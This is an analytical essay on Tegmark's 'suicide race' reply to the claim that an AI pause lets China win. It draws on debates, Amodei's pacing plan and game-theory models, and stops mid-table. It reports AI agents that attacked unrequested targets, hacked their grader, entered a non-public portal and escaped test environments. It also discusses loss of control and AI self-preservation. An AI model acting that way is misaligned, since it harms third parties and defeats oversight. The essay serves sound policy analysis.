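# Tegmark's "suicide race" reply to the objection that a pause would let China win

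## The China objection and Tegmark's answer

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank he co-founded to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale disaster. Since 2023 he has argued that AI companies should not build machines far smarter than people until someone knows how to control them. The objection he meets most often is that if the United States pauses or restrains its AI development, China will go ahead and win. Tegmark replies that nobody can win what he calls a "suicide race", because an AI that no one controls would harm the country that built it along with everyone else. On this view, China has its own reasons to hold back.

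### The pause letter and two answers

In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. The signatories warned of "an out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more digital minds", a line quoted in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. The linguist Emily Bender, an early critic, called the letter a "hot mess", partly because she thought talk of doom helps AI companies by making them seem more powerful than they are.

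Tegmark said the six-month pause would give laboratories time to agree on safety standards and society time to adapt. But Tegmark (2023) wrote in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an April essay for TIME magazine, that the complaint he heard "most loudly" was "But China!" He gave two answers that month, in the essay and in an interview on Lex Fridman's podcast.

One answer is that six months is too short for China to catch up, so a pause of that length would not "flip the outcome of the geopolitical race". This leaves open the possibility that the race is worth winning. The argument depends on the size of the American lead, for which the essay gives no figure, and it gets weaker as the pause gets longer.

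His other answer would apply to a pause of any length, and it depends on how he expects AI to develop. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human level at essentially all of those tasks. Tegmark expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short, because designing AI is itself a cognitive task. He takes the idea from the mathematician Irving J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Technology has always helped to build better technology, but people have always been involved and have set the pace. Tegmark wrote that without them, a cycle of improvement that now lasts years might last weeks or hours.

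Tegmark fears loss of control, in which people, including the builders, can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The system need not be malicious or conscious for this to happen. Humans drove the West African black rhino extinct without hating rhinos; they were smarter than the rhinos and had other uses for their habitat and horns. Tegmark argued that a superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal would likewise act to preserve itself and gather resources, and people might die as a side effect.

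If the race ends in loss of control, it hardly matters which country gets there. Tegmark mocked the idea that losing control to Chinese minds would be scarier than losing it to alien digital ones. He wrote that the race to superintelligence is "probably a suicide race whose only winner is 'it.'" According to *Max Tegmark*, Video Highlight's summary of the Fridman interview, he said that China's government also worries about losing control and that it had jailed a scientist whose experiments on human reproduction it judged too risky.

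The jailed scientist's case shows that Beijing will punish research it considers dangerous, but it is weak evidence for how Beijing would treat AGI. Those experiments offered the Chinese state no military or economic advantage, so it gave up little by forbidding them. By contrast, Tegmark conceded in the TIME essay that AGI could bring "enormous wealth and power" to governments even before superintelligence arrives.

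### From slogan to definition

"Suicide race" was mostly a slogan for a year and a half before Tegmark defined it in his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*. There he argued against the entente strategy, a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a coalition of democracies gain and keep a lead in powerful AI. Tegmark wrote that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, whereas in a suicide race both sides lose massively if either one finishes.

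A race could fit both definitions, because an arms race is defined by how the winner fares compared with the loser, and a suicide race by how both fare compared with a world in which nobody finishes. Suppose both countries suffer terribly whoever finishes, but the winner suffers slightly less. A government that was sure its rival would finish would still want to finish first. Tegmark's reply works best if it makes no difference whose machine escapes, and his line about "it" being the only winner suggests he means this case.

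A month later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Tegmark (2024) replied in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, "An AGI race is a suicide race." He argued on national security grounds that a competitive race would leave no time to solve the technical problem of control and would give each side every incentive to hand decisions over to the AI. The country that "won" might then find an uncontrollable system in charge of its own infrastructure, including its nuclear and financial systems.

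Tegmark also drew his strongest conclusions from the evidence in this statement. He accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable, and said that the leading experts agree there is no way to predict or control such a system. He cited the 2023 warning about extinction signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That warning is good evidence against the claim that AGI is almost certainly controllable, but it is not evidence that the signatories think control is impossible, and the three companies went on trying to build AGI.

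In late 2025 Tegmark debated Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The occasion was a new statement from the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. According to the transcript in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark told Ball that people who bring up China confuse two races, only one of which is suicidal. One is a race for economic, technological and military dominance, which a country wins by building powerful tools that it controls. The suicidal one is a race to be the first to release superintelligence that nobody yet knows how to control.

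This improves on the 2023 version because it lets Tegmark accept nearly everything a China hawk believes about competition, including the need for big data centers, and still reject the conclusion. But the race for dominance and the race to superintelligence may involve the same systems. Tegmark's TIME essay lists things developers should never have done with powerful AI, starting with teaching it to code, because an AI would use code to improve itself. Yet a country competing for dominance would also want an AI that writes software. If the same system is both a better tool and a step toward superintelligence, a government cannot pursue one race and stay out of the other without setting a limit somewhere, and its rival would have to be able to verify that limit.

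### What the argument needs

Put together from these texts, the argument has four premises:

1. AGI will probably arrive before anyone can control it.
2. The harm from losing control falls on the builder as well as on the rival.
3. Political leaders can come to see this.
4. They are able to stop their own companies.

Tegmark's reply also has two possible conclusions, and he moves between them. The weaker one is that winning such a race is worth nothing. This follows if AGI comes before control and the harm reaches the builder, without any assumptions about politicians. The stronger one is that China will therefore hold back by itself, which also requires leaders to understand the danger and be able to act on it. The weaker conclusion, even if it is true, leaves part of the China objection standing, because the objection is about what China will do, and China might not stop even if Americans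 would gain nothing by winning.

Tegmark's reply depends mostly on the claim that AGI will come before control. (That the harm reaches the builder is close to true by definition, since losing control means that the builder has lost it too.) He has made this claim repeatedly. "We're much closer to figuring out how to build this stuff" than how to control it, he said in Metacast's *Max Tegmark on AI Superintelligence* (2025). He argues for it most fully in *The Hopium Wars*, where he says that it doesn't matter what year AGI arrives, only whether it arrives before control. He argues that engineers have found it easier to build thinking machines than to understand the brain, just as they built airplanes long before anyone could build a mechanical bird. Progress on control, meanwhile, has been slower than researchers expected. He says that most of the work companies call alignment trains language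 models not to say bad things, when the real task is to build models that do not want bad things. He also expects the first AGI to be a hybrid, a language model joined to memory, databases and other software, and he considers research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive.

Tegmark then challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for keeping AGI under control. He says any company that claims to have a secret plan is lying, because it would have a reason to share a real one: even if it lost the race, it would be better off if the winner's AGI were under control. The argument is clever, but it doesn't prove that the company is lying, since a company might keep a plan secret to avoid revealing how its models work.

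Whether "suicide race" is the right name depends on how likely loss of control is. In 2023 Tegmark cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction. In the debate with Ball he put the chance that people lose control at over 90% if companies may legally launch superintelligence without anything like the approval that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for medicines. The two numbers measure slightly different things, but the gap between them matters. If a government faces a 90% chance of disaster and a 10% chance of a great prize, the prize must be worth nine times the loss for the bet to break even. If the odds are reversed, a prize worth one ninth of the loss is enough. Extinction is a very large loss, and many people would refuse the bet at 10% too. Still, at 10% the race is a reckless gamble that somebody might win,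 so Tegmark's case for calling it suicide rests on his own judgment rather than on the survey.

In *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, a clip from the Fridman interview, Tegmark says he is "very confident" that companies will lose control of AGI if they build it very soon and as a black box that they do not understand. He is also "quite confident" that people can build it safely, given more time. Once somebody learns to control AGI, being first would again be an advantage, and by Tegmark's definition the suicide race would turn back into an arms race. A government that expects to solve the problem just in time will already see the contest as an arms race. Tegmark says he disagrees on this point with Amodei and others who favor the entente strategy, who agree that smarter-than-human machines could take over but predict that they themselves will not lose control.

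### Tool AI, and whether anyone can pause alone

Tegmark's alternative to racing is "tool AI", which people can control and use to reach specific goals. He includes self-driving cars and AI for medical research in this category. He also includes today's military AI, because commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons. He thinks tools can deliver almost everything people now hope to get from AI.

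*The Hopium Wars* proposes that each country first adopt binding safety standards for AI, light for harmless products and strict for dangerous ones, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. Regulators approve a jet engine only if its failure rate is below 0.0001% per hour, and Tegmark wants makers of the most dangerous systems, including AGI, to provide a similar quantitative guarantee. Nobody can do so at present, so AGI would stay off the market, like a drug awaiting approval. For potentially uncontrollable AGI, the standards would cover development as well as sale, as they do for biological work that could start a pandemic. Regulators in different countries would then compare and harmonize their rules. After restraining their own companies, the United States and China would join in "strong-arming the rest of the world" so that no developer could escape to a country with weak laws. Tegmark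 expects both powers to end up far richer this way than either would by dominating the planet.

Tegmark says that beneficial AGI would be worth waiting for even if it took "another couple of decades", which is a much longer pause than the 2023 letter called for. His answer about timing does not work for a pause that long, since nobody can promise that China will not catch up in twenty years. His reply to the China objection then depends entirely on the claim that China does not want uncontrollable AI either.

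Tegmark says that countries would adopt these standards "purely out of national self-interest", just as they regulate drugs and food for their own benefit. But the comparison fails in an important respect, because a US ban on an unsafe drug protects Americans even if China sells it, whereas a US ban on uncontrollable AGI would not protect them if China built it. Most of the benefit of an AGI standard therefore depends on what other countries do.

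Tegmark seemed to see this in 2023. He said Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had not agreed to the six-month halt because of commercial and geopolitical pressure, and concluded, "No player can pause alone." Altman had publicly described the worst case as "lights-out for all of us", so he knew the danger included him. According to Video Highlight's summary of the interview, Tegmark explained that shareholders can replace an executive who slows down, and that only outside pressure on the whole industry would let every company stop together.

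The claim that no player can pause alone is compatible, up to a point, with the claim that states will restrain themselves out of self-interest. A government can supply the outside pressure that companies lack. It can bind all of its own firms on the same day, which removes the commercial pressure to race because none of them loses ground at home by stopping. This does nothing about the geopolitical pressure, because no authority can bind Washington and Beijing as they can bind their companies. If the race is suicidal in the strict sense, neither government should need such an authority, since it gains nothing by continuing whatever the other does. But on Tegmark's account, Altman and Hassabis also had nothing to gain by continuing, and they still did.

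In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark writes that if the West pursues the entente strategy, it "virtually guarantees that China will too", and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. This prediction fits the claim that China may well stop if the United States stops but probably will not if the United States speeds up, which is more modest than his claim that states will act purely for themselves.

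## The case for staying ahead of China

Tegmark's reply is most persuasive to people who already agree that whoever builds AGI soon will probably lose control of it. Many who want the United States to stay ahead do not agree. Some expect the builder to keep control, which would make this an ordinary arms race that one side could win. Others, including Amodei, take loss of control seriously but still think a Chinese lead would be too dangerous to allow.

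### Whether the builder keeps control

In Tegmark's debate with Ball, the host asked both for their "p(doom)", roughly the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction if governments add no new rules. Tegmark said over 90%. Ball said "0.01% or something like that," according to Cognitive Revolution's transcript, though the host later misquoted this as 0.1%. Ball wrote afterwards that he had made up his number on the spot because he considers the concept unserious.

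The host called this gap the crux of the debate, but Ball and Tegmark were estimating different things. Ball meant the chance that AI systems take over the world and kill large numbers of people, while Tegmark meant the chance that people lose control, whether or not anybody dies. Ball also said that being able to describe a dangerous superintelligence doesn't make it likely that anyone will build one, so his low number partly reflects doubt that it will ever exist. That doubt does little to support the China objection, because China can't win a race to superintelligence if nobody is going to build it.

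Ball's arguments were more convincing than the number he gave. He suspects that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies would call the government rather than release a model that seemed able to overthrow it. He also thinks that people who forecast disaster treat AI like a meteor and forget that society adapts. Someone who saw the AI tools of 2025 five years early, he said, would have concluded that there could be no software engineers left. He expects that by about 2030 an AI will have solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and will be speeding up AI research, without posing the risks that worry Tegmark. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, would not have sold it if they had known what it would do, but the drug was complicated and they didn't realize.

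Events in 2026 gave some support to each side. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He says similar but milder incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that OpenAI's agents also got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia, and that the company has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. OpenAI then paused training and canceled a release, much as Ball would have predicted. But the agents broke out of test environments, and a company's good judgment about what to release doesn't protect against a model that does damage during testing.

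This shows that a leading developer could not reliably contain systems well short of superintelligence, though it was not loss of control in Tegmark's sense, because nobody was hurt and OpenAI could still stop its own training. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, tested weaker AI models overseeing stronger ones in four games and found that oversight got less reliable as the gap in ability grew. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted in Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also says that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or giving it goals that people would want it to have.

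Amodei answers that the odds are not fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He argues that whether developers lose control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Still, the claim that the odds depend on choices is hard to dispute, and Tegmark accepts it. His 90% applies to a world without regulation, and he told Ball he was optimistic because he expects governments to step in. He and Amodei disagree about whether a country that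 is racing will make the careful choices.

### Tyranny and extinction

A critic can accept that humans might lose control of AI and still be more afraid of China winning the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case at length in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years, and used the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much such a lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and might let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the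 rival could launch them.

He also feared what a dictator would do at home. Every past dictatorship has depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders or join a coup. A ruler with robotic forces and near-perfect lie detection would not have that problem and could stay in power permanently.

Amodei's entente strategy, also from 2024, responds to the same fear. In the strategy, as quoted in Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* (also titled *The Hopium Wars*), the coalition of democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI. Amodei has kept to this view. In a January 2026 essay, he listed repression by autocratic states as a risk alongside AI seizing power and individuals making bioweapons. He concluded, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies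 and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

The two dangers are linked, because a dictator can only use superintelligence to rule the world if it obeys him. Suppose that a Chinese government in control of superintelligence would have a 60% chance of imposing a permanent global dictatorship. If builders lose control 90% of the time, the overall chance of that dictatorship is 6%, since it can only happen in the remaining tenth of cases. If builders lose control 10% of the time, the chance is 54%. So two people can have the same opinion of the Chinese Communist Party and still rank the dangers in opposite order, just because they disagree about control. (How bad the two outcomes are is a further question. People living under a tyranny are at least alive and might one day get rid of it, although Aschenbrenner's point is that this time they might not.)

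When readers of *The Hopium Wars* raised the fear of permanent tyranny, Tegmark replied that it did not change his conclusion. He wrote that even someone who thinks tyranny much more likely than extinction would be "crazy" to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it, and that China would be too. He argued that the US and China could instead keep building more powerful tools, while nuclear deterrence would still discourage either from trying to conquer the other. He added that people who make the China argument usually dismiss the risk of extinction.

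That last remark is unfair to Tegmark's best opponents. Aschenbrenner expected "extreme safety risks" once AI began to improve itself, and Amodei considers loss of control a serious danger. The rest of Tegmark's answer is sound advice for someone deciding whether AGI should exist at all, but it is less useful to a government that expects China to build AGI anyway. In that case, an American pause would leave the danger of losing control in place and add the danger of a Chinese AI that works as intended.

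A world of tools might not keep deterrence intact either. Some of the weapons on Aschenbrenner's list, such as better sensors for finding submarines and huge numbers of cheap missile interceptors, sound like tools that commanders could control.

Ball also worries about tyranny, but China isn't his main concern. He told the debate's host that he doesn't really know what losing the AI race to China means, and that Chinese technological dominance would be bad but isn't his nightmare. His nightmare is a state run by the few people who control AI, with a protected middle class below them and a large, powerless underclass at the bottom. He thinks licensing rules of the kind Tegmark wants would make this more likely, because someone has to build at least parts of superintelligence to find out whether it is safe, and under a ban a specially approved group would have a monopoly on that work. Tegmark's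 proposal for the United States and China to impose the rules on everyone else doesn't ease this worry. Tegmark can answer that unrestricted superintelligence would also concentrate power, since it would make everyone else's labor worthless, but that is a reason to fear both approaches.

### Using a lead to buy safety

Aschenbrenner also wanted a large lead because it would leave time for safety, which is probably the best argument against Tegmark. If the United States is two years ahead when AI starts to improve itself, it can use part of that lead to delay for six months, for example, or to give much of its computing power to safety research, whereas with a two-month lead it can't stop to check anything without risking its lead. He thought a treaty was fanciful, because any government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand what it could gain by breaking out of the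 treaty first.

Amodei made a similar argument in an interview with ChinaTalk. He said he did not want the two countries to be neck and neck because he still worried about racing. If they were, the economic and military value of AI would make it rational for both to keep developing it unless they had very strong evidence of danger.

By September 2026 he thought he had such evidence, and called on the industry to slow down. His essay that month gave two reasons. He feared that the swarm of OpenAI agents could be strong enough in 6 to 12 months to take over the entire internet. He also wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He did not regret ignoring the 2023 pause letter. Models back then, he wrote, were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn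 about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so an extra year or two would be worth having.

Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei calls this "pacing" and says it does not mean halting training or technical progress. In the November sequel he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", giving as one reason that authoritarian states must not build AI first. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he said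 in December he would support a pause only as a verifiable global freeze that included China.

These positions are compatible if the American lead is measured in time. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports that Amodei would let the democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more than that, China could pass them. Tegmark's first answer in 2023, about the six-month pause, had the same structure.

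Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, thinks Amodei contradicts himself. In his reading, Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that in China the same systems will obey the state. The passage Bauschard quotes does not support this criticism. In it, Amodei says that the Chinese projects will run the alignment risks, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. He assumes that China's AI is obedient only in the case where the projects avoid those risks.

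Bauschard does not challenge the weaker part of the passage, Amodei's claim that Chinese projects will run risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". The main example in Amodei's essay is an American company that failed to prevent them. If American developers are not much more careful than Chinese ones, who is ahead matters far less for safety, and Amodei's case has to rest on what China would do with an AI it controlled.

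Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, puts the American lead in research at only a few months. A country that may slow down only by the length of its lead could not gain that much time. Parrack's solution is to measure the lead in computing power instead. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and since AI now does part of the research, more computing power makes research faster. One leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The United States could then match China's pace with a fraction of its computers and use the rest for safety and security. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly estimates that a tenfold advantage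 in computing power amounts to a lead of one to two years.

So slowing down looks less risky than the China objection suggests, at least for a year or so. But a lead only helps if China can't steal it. Parrack points out that China could close much of the gap overnight by copying American models or the methods behind them, and that the companies are not on track to keep out a determined state. A very large lead could also provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

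Tegmark's main objection to buying time is that it doesn't help unless someone finds a way to control superintelligence. If nobody has when the lead runs out, the leader must either stop anyway or risk building it. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. But he also says the United States must not fall behind. He does not explain which commitment would take priority if the two conflicted, and that is the most important case for the entente strategy.

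### What a rival would do with a pause

In Washington, the usual, simpler version of the China objection is that China would use an American pause to catch up and then pull ahead. Amodei cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Some objected even to Amodei's limited slowdown. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with President Trump, who had been posting about winning that week.

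Some people who want restraint concede part of the objection that a pause would let China win. The presenter of *Cognitive Revolution* signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence, but said when introducing the debate that a truly unilateral ban poses competitive risks that "aren't easily hand-waved away".

How much China could gain depends on what the United States stops doing. Under the pacing Parrack describes, American companies would slow their research but keep deploying the AI they have. Even if research in the two countries ended up level, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces. Tegmark would also let companies keep building and selling AI tools. China would gain far less from either policy than from a general halt to AI development. But Parrack's estimate depends on the gap in computing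 power, and might not hold if American export controls on chips failed. It is also of little use in judging the kind of twenty-year pause Tegmark is prepared to accept.

Tegmark argues that a long pause would not let China win, because the Communist Party would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. Smith, an economics blogger who takes the danger seriously, is less confident, and lists making China "properly scared" among the things safety advocates still have to do. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept any deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to use threats to get a mutual one. If he is right, two parts of Amodei's plan conflict, because Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that hold it back. China's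 government might refuse those terms even if it feared uncontrolled AI as much as Tegmark hopes.

### Where tools end

Tegmark's alternative to the race depends on a distinction between tools and AI that people cannot control. Several readers of *The Hopium Wars* thought this distinction would not hold. One said that most people take "tool" to mean something like a hammer, which does nothing on its own, whereas Tegmark's definition would include an agent that acts independently as long as somebody could control it. On that reading, "build tool AI" just means "build AI safely". Another argued that a perfectly controllable assistant could still help its user build something uncontrollable, perhaps in response to a single request.

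Tegmark replied that he had deliberately defined tool AI as controllable, and that the burden of proof should fall on the company, not the regulator. He accepted the point about assistants and said reasonable standards would presumably ban completely unrestricted ones and allow more limited versions. He compared controllable tools that can do great harm to plastic explosives, since the law already limits who may use those and how.

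Ball raised the same problem as a legal objection. He said any statute would have to define superintelligence, and would probably ban whatever model came two generations after the current one, along with much that people would want. Tegmark replied that the law need not define it. He argued that banning drugs that cause babies to be born without limbs would have been the wrong response to thalidomide, because the next drug might damage the kidneys instead. Regulators ask the company to measure the side effects, and independent experts then weigh them against the benefits.

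Ball objected that nobody can prove a negative. He said aviation regulators ask for evidence that a plane's many parts meet technical standards, not for proof that it will never crash. He also feared that a regulator would drift from its purpose and block useful models because they might eliminate jobs. But on the narrow question of takeover, the two men were closer than their probability estimates suggest. Ball said he would be unconcerned, though not supportive, if the law required only that the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. Tegmark said he would be very happy to start by only requiring companies to make a good quantitative case that their system will not overthrow the government.

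Tegmark's answer solves the problem of definition by requiring developers to prove they can control their systems, but that proof does not yet exist. A developer whose agents had just broken out of their test environments could hardly guarantee control of them. His standard might therefore rule out some systems that companies were building in 2026, even though those systems were well short of superintelligence.

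Amodei draws a different line, at the point where one model helps to build the next. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that relays a Reuters report, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve its successor, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A waiting period is much easier to define than superintelligence and sacrifices far less than a ban. It also only delays the step, whereas Tegmark wants to forbid it until somebody can show that it is safe. The stricter the line, the more a country gives up by observing it alone, and Tegmark's line would deprive the United States of some of its best models if China did not draw one too.

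## Whether a shared danger makes rivals stop

Tegmark expects China to hold back out of self-interest, but a danger can threaten two countries equally and still stop neither. Whether each country stops depends on how much it would gain or lose by stopping, given what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematics of such decisions, can make this precise.

### Two kinds of race

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. People who think nobody can stop the AI race usually have this game in mind. In their view, both countries would prefer that neither raced, but each is better off racing whatever its rival does.

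In a coordination game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but may race if it expects the other to race. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. Mutual racing is the only stable outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a coordination game mutual restraint is stable too, so two countries that manage to stop have no reason to start again.

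Tegmark's definition of a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either finishes, doesn't settle which game the countries are playing. An example with invented numbers shows why. Two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and if both pause each gets 0.5. A catastrophe costs each of them C, whoever causes it. A state that races alone causes a catastrophe 15% of the time and otherwise wins. If both race, each brings its own independent 15% risk, so the chance of catastrophe rises to 27.75%, and otherwise each wins half the time. On average, a state can expect these results:

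| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| **State races** | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.36 − 0.2775C |

If C is below about 2.33, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 2.33 and 2.83, they are in a coordination game, where it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. Above 2.83, pausing is always better, even if the rival races. Extinction is surely more than three times as bad as winning is good, so the example so far favors Tegmark.

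If the second racer adds no risk, perhaps because the first AI to arrive determines everyone's fate and both states are equally careless, the chance of catastrophe is 15% whether one state races or both do. Against a racing rival, a state gets −0.15C if it pauses and 0.425 − 0.15C if it races. Racing is better by 0.425 however large C is, so mutual racing is always stable in this case. Mutual pausing is still stable too once C passes 2.33.

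Raising the risk to 90% per racer, close to Tegmark's own estimate, greatly strengthens his argument if the risks are independent. Pausing is then always better once C exceeds about 0.06, so almost any catastrophe is bad enough to justify it. But if the second racer adds no risk, joining a racing rival is still slightly better, by 0.05. Tegmark's conclusion therefore depends on whether joining the race makes catastrophe more likely, as well as on how likely catastrophe is, which is what the public argument has mostly been about.

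### How competition wears away safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early model of how rivals choose between speed and care. Several teams, each with some level of skill, race to build the first powerful AI and decide how cautious to be. Caution slows a team down, but the winner's level of caution is the probability that its AI turns out safe. The model's "enmity" scale runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as disaster.

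Suppose two teams have enmity of 1, differences in skill matter no more than differences in caution, and no team knows its own skill or any other team's. Each team takes only half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams have enmity of 0.5 instead, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

Tegmark's reply to the China objection is in effect that enmity should be low, since a government has low enmity by definition if it thinks disaster would be far worse than a Chinese victory. The model supports his reply in that case. But every team in the model keeps building, so it can show when rivals will be careful but not when they will stop.

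Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND, found that restraint can become stable when the shared harm from dangerous AGI exceeds the advantage a country could expect to gain by speeding up. For example, if speeding up while its rival held back would raise a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, the harm would only have to exceed 30% of the difference in value between coming first and coming second. Above that threshold, the countries' situation changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game.

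Mutual acceleration is always stable in this model, because the shared cost is the same whether one country speeds up or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the risk. They also assume that AGI developed at the normal pace carries none of this cost, which Tegmark would dispute. The choice they describe is closer to Amodei's pacing than to a ban.

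They also study a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to speed up permanently if the other cheats, which can sustain restraint even when the first-mover advantage is larger than the danger. The threat works best while AGI is probably far off and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. As AGI gets closer, less time remains to punish cheating, so this kind of cooperation may be harder for countries that wait until the danger is obvious.

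### The "suicide region"

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first released in December 2025, Tan (2026) uses almost the same phrase as Tegmark but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Tan describes a "suicide region" in which states deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it, and making the shared catastrophe worse does not deter them.

Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of the project, D the loss each side suffers in a catastrophe and π the probability that the AI is safe. If the winner takes everything, the state that deploys first can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I, while the other can expect −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe term is the same for both, so leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I. But leading has a positive expected value only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. The suicide region is where πV lies between those two limits.

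For example, suppose the AI has an even chance of being safe, the project costs 1 and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10. A state would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 2, but it expects a net gain only if the prize is worth more than 12. If the loss from a catastrophe is 20, the second threshold rises to 22 and the first stays at 2. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason not to start one.

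Fear can even speed up the race. If a state thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's, the worse the possible catastrophe, the stronger its reason to build the AI first. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium". American arguments that staying ahead is safer follow this reasoning. Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the rewards.

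The calculation leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. Suppose the prize is worth 5 in the example where a catastrophe is a loss of 10. A state that deploys can expect −3.5 and a state that comes second can expect −5, but if neither deploys, both get 0. Neither would want to deploy if it trusted the other not to, so this is a coordination game after all. Tan excludes the outcome where neither deploys by assuming that the race has already begun and that each side takes the other's acceleration for granted, whereas Abraham and colleagues describe countries that can still choose whether to start. Each side's expectations matter more than whether the race has begun, because two countries already racing could still stop if each came to believe that the other would.

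Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful. They argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interest. Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. Their model has four variables: how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how costly an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, and how uncertain the technology is. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and a state that pauses accepts none. The result is one of four "worlds":

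| World | What the states do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe would cost too much for racing to pay |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each wants to do what the other does |
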